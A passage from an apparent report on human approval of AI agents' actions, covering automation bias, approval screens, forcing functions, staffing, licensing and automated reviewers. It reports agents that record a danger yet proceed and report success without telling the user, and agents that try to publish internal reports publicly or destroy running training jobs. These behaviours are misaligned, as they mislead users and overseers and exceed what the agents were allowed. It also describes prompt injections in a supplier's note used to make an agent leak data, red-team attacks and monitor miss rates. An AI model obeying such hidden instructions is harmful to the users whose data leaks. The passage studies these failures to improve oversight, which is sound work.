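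The calculation also assumes that requests arrive evenly. If 200 of the 400 come in the last two hours before a payment deadline, four approvers can answer only 160 of them, even if nobody takes a break. The organisation then has to hold 40 payments overnight, add a fifth approver or accept quicker reviews. Capping each approver at 50 requests, roughly the point at which Anthropic's testers performed worst, would raise the number of approvers needed to eight.

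More time does not guarantee better decisions. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites one experiment in which people with more time were more likely to move far enough away from a wrong AI prediction, and another in which extra time made people who had already decided for themselves more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also reports that research on time pressure is mixed. The case for three minutes is that a finance manager cannot open the supplier's contract in ten seconds, though a manager with three minutes may still not open it.

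### Rest and rotation

The sleep studies of air traffic controllers are a good reason to require a minimum rest between shifts, but nobody has measured how many bad requests approvers miss after too little sleep. The evidence for breaks is also indirect. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks and shared shifts for long-running tasks, based on research into automation rather than trials with approvers.

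Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotation, in which people move between tasks or alternate between doing the same task with and without AI. A finance manager might approve the agent's payments on most days and prepare payments by hand on Fridays. This would give the manager a change and maintain the skill needed to recognise a bad payment. Scheduling breaks and rotations also avoids relying on people to notice when they are tired.

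### Competence in the subject

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified four studies that found no automation bias, all of which tested experts on tasks from their own work. Among the studies that did find bias, it was much weaker in those that tested such experts. Five of the studies that found bias gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend.

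Experts in these studies differed from online workers in motivation as well as knowledge, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The survey suggests that lack of incentive was a large part of the cause. A standard that required only a qualification could therefore fail to address motivation.

Approvers also need to be competent in the subject of the request. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely on AI too much just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. A standard could require organisations to qualify people for specific kinds of request, so that someone might approve supplier payments but not changes to a database.

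### Evidence that the agent did not write

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* provides the most direct test of any of these requirements by comparing four approval screens. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to fill the report file with individual invoice records instead. It then requests approval to send the auditor that file. The user has permitted both the tool and the recipient, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

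| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

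People with more evidence also refused more acceptable requests, so some of the improvement came from greater caution. But they became better at telling acceptable requests from unacceptable ones too. Between the first screen and the last, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, while the criterion (c) fell from about 0.8 to 0.2.

Most of the gain came from showing the facts at all. Linking them to their consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The facts came from a recorder that does not rely on the agent's description of its work. The researchers did not compare this with an equally detailed account written by the agent, so the experiment cannot show how much the recorder's independence mattered.

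Independence also matters because an approver who relies on an agent's final report may not learn of a danger the agent recorded. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens and found that they often recorded a danger but went ahead anyway. In one case, an agent noted that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then confirmed the booking and reported success without telling the user. Depending on the model, this pattern appeared in 50% to 87% of harmful runs by agents that reasoned before acting.

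An independent record can also be wrong. In a separate check, the monitor behind the consequence display missed seven of 120 violations and gave no clear result on six more. An approver who trusts the display would probably approve the seven it missed. A standard should therefore require that approvers can open the underlying records and that the display shows where evidence is missing.

### Making approvers think before they agree

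A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before accepting advice. In the best-known experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested what to replace and explained why. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

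When the AI was wrong, people working without it identified the right ingredient 49% of the time. The figure was 8% for people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately and 27% for those with a forcing step. Forcing thus recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost to wrong advice. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

Over all the questions, however, forcing made almost no difference: people answered 57% correctly with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. That trade-off would be poor for routine approvals. If 10 of 1,000 requests were bad, the same changes in accuracy would lead to about two more correct decisions on bad requests and about 50 fewer on acceptable ones. Forcing makes more sense for the few requests where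 a wrong approval would do great damage.

People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing than other participants did on the full task, which was to identify the ingredient and choose a replacement. Both groups improved by a similar amount at identifying the ingredient. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, which matters when approvers can switch approval off.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied work closer to the approver's job. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging each one, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

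People asked about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those given the "what if" questions, but not significantly less often than those asked nothing. Asking both kinds of question brought no further benefit. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so an organisation should not choose a design by asking approvers which they prefer. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than no questions. The experiment is weak support for adding such questions to approval requests.

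Other results are no clearer. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to agree with an AI's diagnosis if they recorded a provisional one of their own before seeing it. That is an improvement only if the AI was wrong in the cases where they disagreed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

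Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking approvers questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Nobody has tested whether written answers improve approval decisions, and a busy manager could paste "matches purchase order" every time. An answer that software can check, such as the bank's country in the previous section's example, is harder to fake and would have exposed the Northgate forgery.

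### Freedom to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so required extra effort. By analogy, a standard should forbid a design in which approving a payment takes one click but refusing it requires filling in a form.

Incentives, as well as effort on the screen, can discourage careful review. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and Cigna's monthly scorecard for its doctors could have had that effect. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and reward careful review instead. They would also separate roles so that approvers don't benefit from the actions they approve. For example, a purchasing director whose bonus depends on deliveries should not decide whether to pay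 a doubtful supplier.

Researchers have not compared approvers who are protected from penalties with approvers who are not. If a standard includes such protection, the protection needs to cover honest mistakes. The cautious approver in the first section caught most of the bad requests, but most of that approver's refusals blocked legitimate work. Approvers cannot know in advance which refusals are correct, so a rule that protected only correct ones would not help them.

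### A second approver

Experiments give only modest support for a second checker. Having two people search together failed to raise detection of rare targets in Wolfe's laboratory. English breast screening uses two readers, but both are highly practised specialists.

Even when two approvers make unrelated mistakes, adding the second helps less if each works less hard than they would alone. Two people who each catch 60% of bad requests will together catch 84%. If each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 37%, the pair will catch 1 − 0.63² = 60%, the same as one person working alone.

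Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers and found that it could become unclear who was responsible. This was a paper exercise, so it doesn't show how often that happens. They recommend defining each person's role more clearly. In a payments office, one approver could compare the account with the contract while the other phones the supplier, and neither would see the other's answer until both had finished.

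Requiring a second approver for every request would also be expensive. In the staffing example, 400 requests would become 800 reviews, and the organisation would need seven approvers instead of four. Two approvers make most sense for rare, irreversible actions, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records.

### Testing the other requirements

Research directly supports periodic testing as a way to assess approvers, since studies have already used planted errors to measure how many bad actions people approve. The evidence on whether testing improves their performance is mixed.

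An organisation could also use seeded tests to learn which of the other requirements work for its own staff. It could give half of its approvers an independent record of the agent's actions, leave the other half with the old screen, and compare the groups' detection and false alarm rates after three months. Requiring such comparisons would gradually replace analogies with direct evidence. Small offices would have to pool their results, because a few approvers would see too few tests.

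### The case for binding the approver

One view is that approvers should carry a personal duty, as doctors, pilots and air traffic controllers do. An entry examination would exclude a new accounts clerk who does not know why a foreign account is suspicious. A duty to stop when unfit would apply to an engineer in the seventeenth hour of a shift. A licence could also help approvers resist pressure, because "I would lose my licence" is a better answer to an impatient director than "I am not sure about this one." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers some support, noting that automation bias appears to vary with accountability.

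The main objection to licensing is that licensed people also approve what they have not properly checked. The Baltimore and Washington doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and doctors signed Cigna's denials. Supporters of licensing could answer that in those cases no regulator was enforcing a duty to review machine-prepared work. But even under strict enforcement, an approver who receives sixty long requests an hour would not have time to read them.

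Approvers of payments, database changes and prescriptions need different knowledge, so a single licence would test very little of what each one's work requires. It would be more practical to add a duty of review to existing licences, such as a pharmacist's, and to rely on employers' own qualifications for jobs that have no licence.

### The case for binding the organisation

The opposite view starts from the fact that approvers do not usually choose how many requests they receive, what the screen shows, how long the shift lasts or what the penalty for delay is. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and that developers and the organisations that deploy agents should share it. They propose that developers build the displays and checks, and that deploying organisations provide training, breaks, suitable roles and practice without AI.

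Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and responsibility, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Their taking the blame protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A standard that bound only the approver could make this worse, because the employer could point to the approver's signed promise.

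Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, doubts that people can perform the oversight that many policies demand. He would require public agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm that depends on it. For approvers, this would mean running seeded tests before an agent goes live, and not giving the agent access to payments if the approvers fail them.

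Some critics say these demands are excessive because people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas with an agent, a person has to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The first reply is stronger because it would hold even if agents stopped improving.

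A more serious difficulty is that organisations can comply only on paper. Uber, for example, banned phone use at the wheel but rarely checked whether operators obeyed. Requirements for organisations therefore need outcomes that outsiders can check, such as the detection rate on seeded tests. Such requirements are also poorly suited to a single developer who both runs an agent and approves its actions, because there is nobody else to share the work.

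Placing the main duty on the organisation would not excuse every approver. The treasurer who approved a payment during a phone call was rested and knew enough to do better, and could have waited until the call ended. It is reasonable to hold approvers responsible for what they control, including saying so when they are unfit or do not understand a request, provided that the employer lets them stop.

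### The case for leaving routine approval to machines

If people review streams of similar requests poorly, an organisation could stop giving them that task. Auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. In another evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs used hidden instructions to try to make agents leak data or commit fraud. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode.

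Anthropic also describes mistakes that auto mode stopped inside the company. One agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another was about to stop processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and destroy training jobs in progress. A person who had been approving the agent's commands for hours might have approved either action.

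The number of agents is another argument for automation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists ways these systems can fail, including oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene. An organisation can copy agents in seconds, so it cannot keep pace indefinitely by hiring more approvers.

Automation could also improve the human decisions that remain. If an automated reviewer settled 360 of the 400 daily requests in the staffing example, one approver would have nearly ten minutes for each of the other 40, enough time to open a contract and phone a supplier.

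However, the result depends on the reviewer and the actions it faces. In the same evaluation by Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model using the automated reviewer in Codex, though OpenAI has since released a new version. On the ambiguous instructions in AmPermBench, an earlier version of auto mode allowed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. If four of the 400 daily requests were bad, a reviewer with that miss rate would let through about 3.2 a day. People who performed like Anthropic's testers would let through about 3.5, only slightly more.

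The few decisions left to people may also be the hardest, and approvers will have less practice at making them. A standard could therefore combine automation with exercises in doing the work by hand, and require more than a single click to overrule the automated reviewer.

Anthropic made auto mode the default but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its own experiment gives little reason to expect that an ordinary approval click will protect against bad changes. An engineer who reviews five such changes a day, with an independent record of each and time to check it, would work under very different conditions from the testers, but nobody has measured how many bad changes that engineer would catch.
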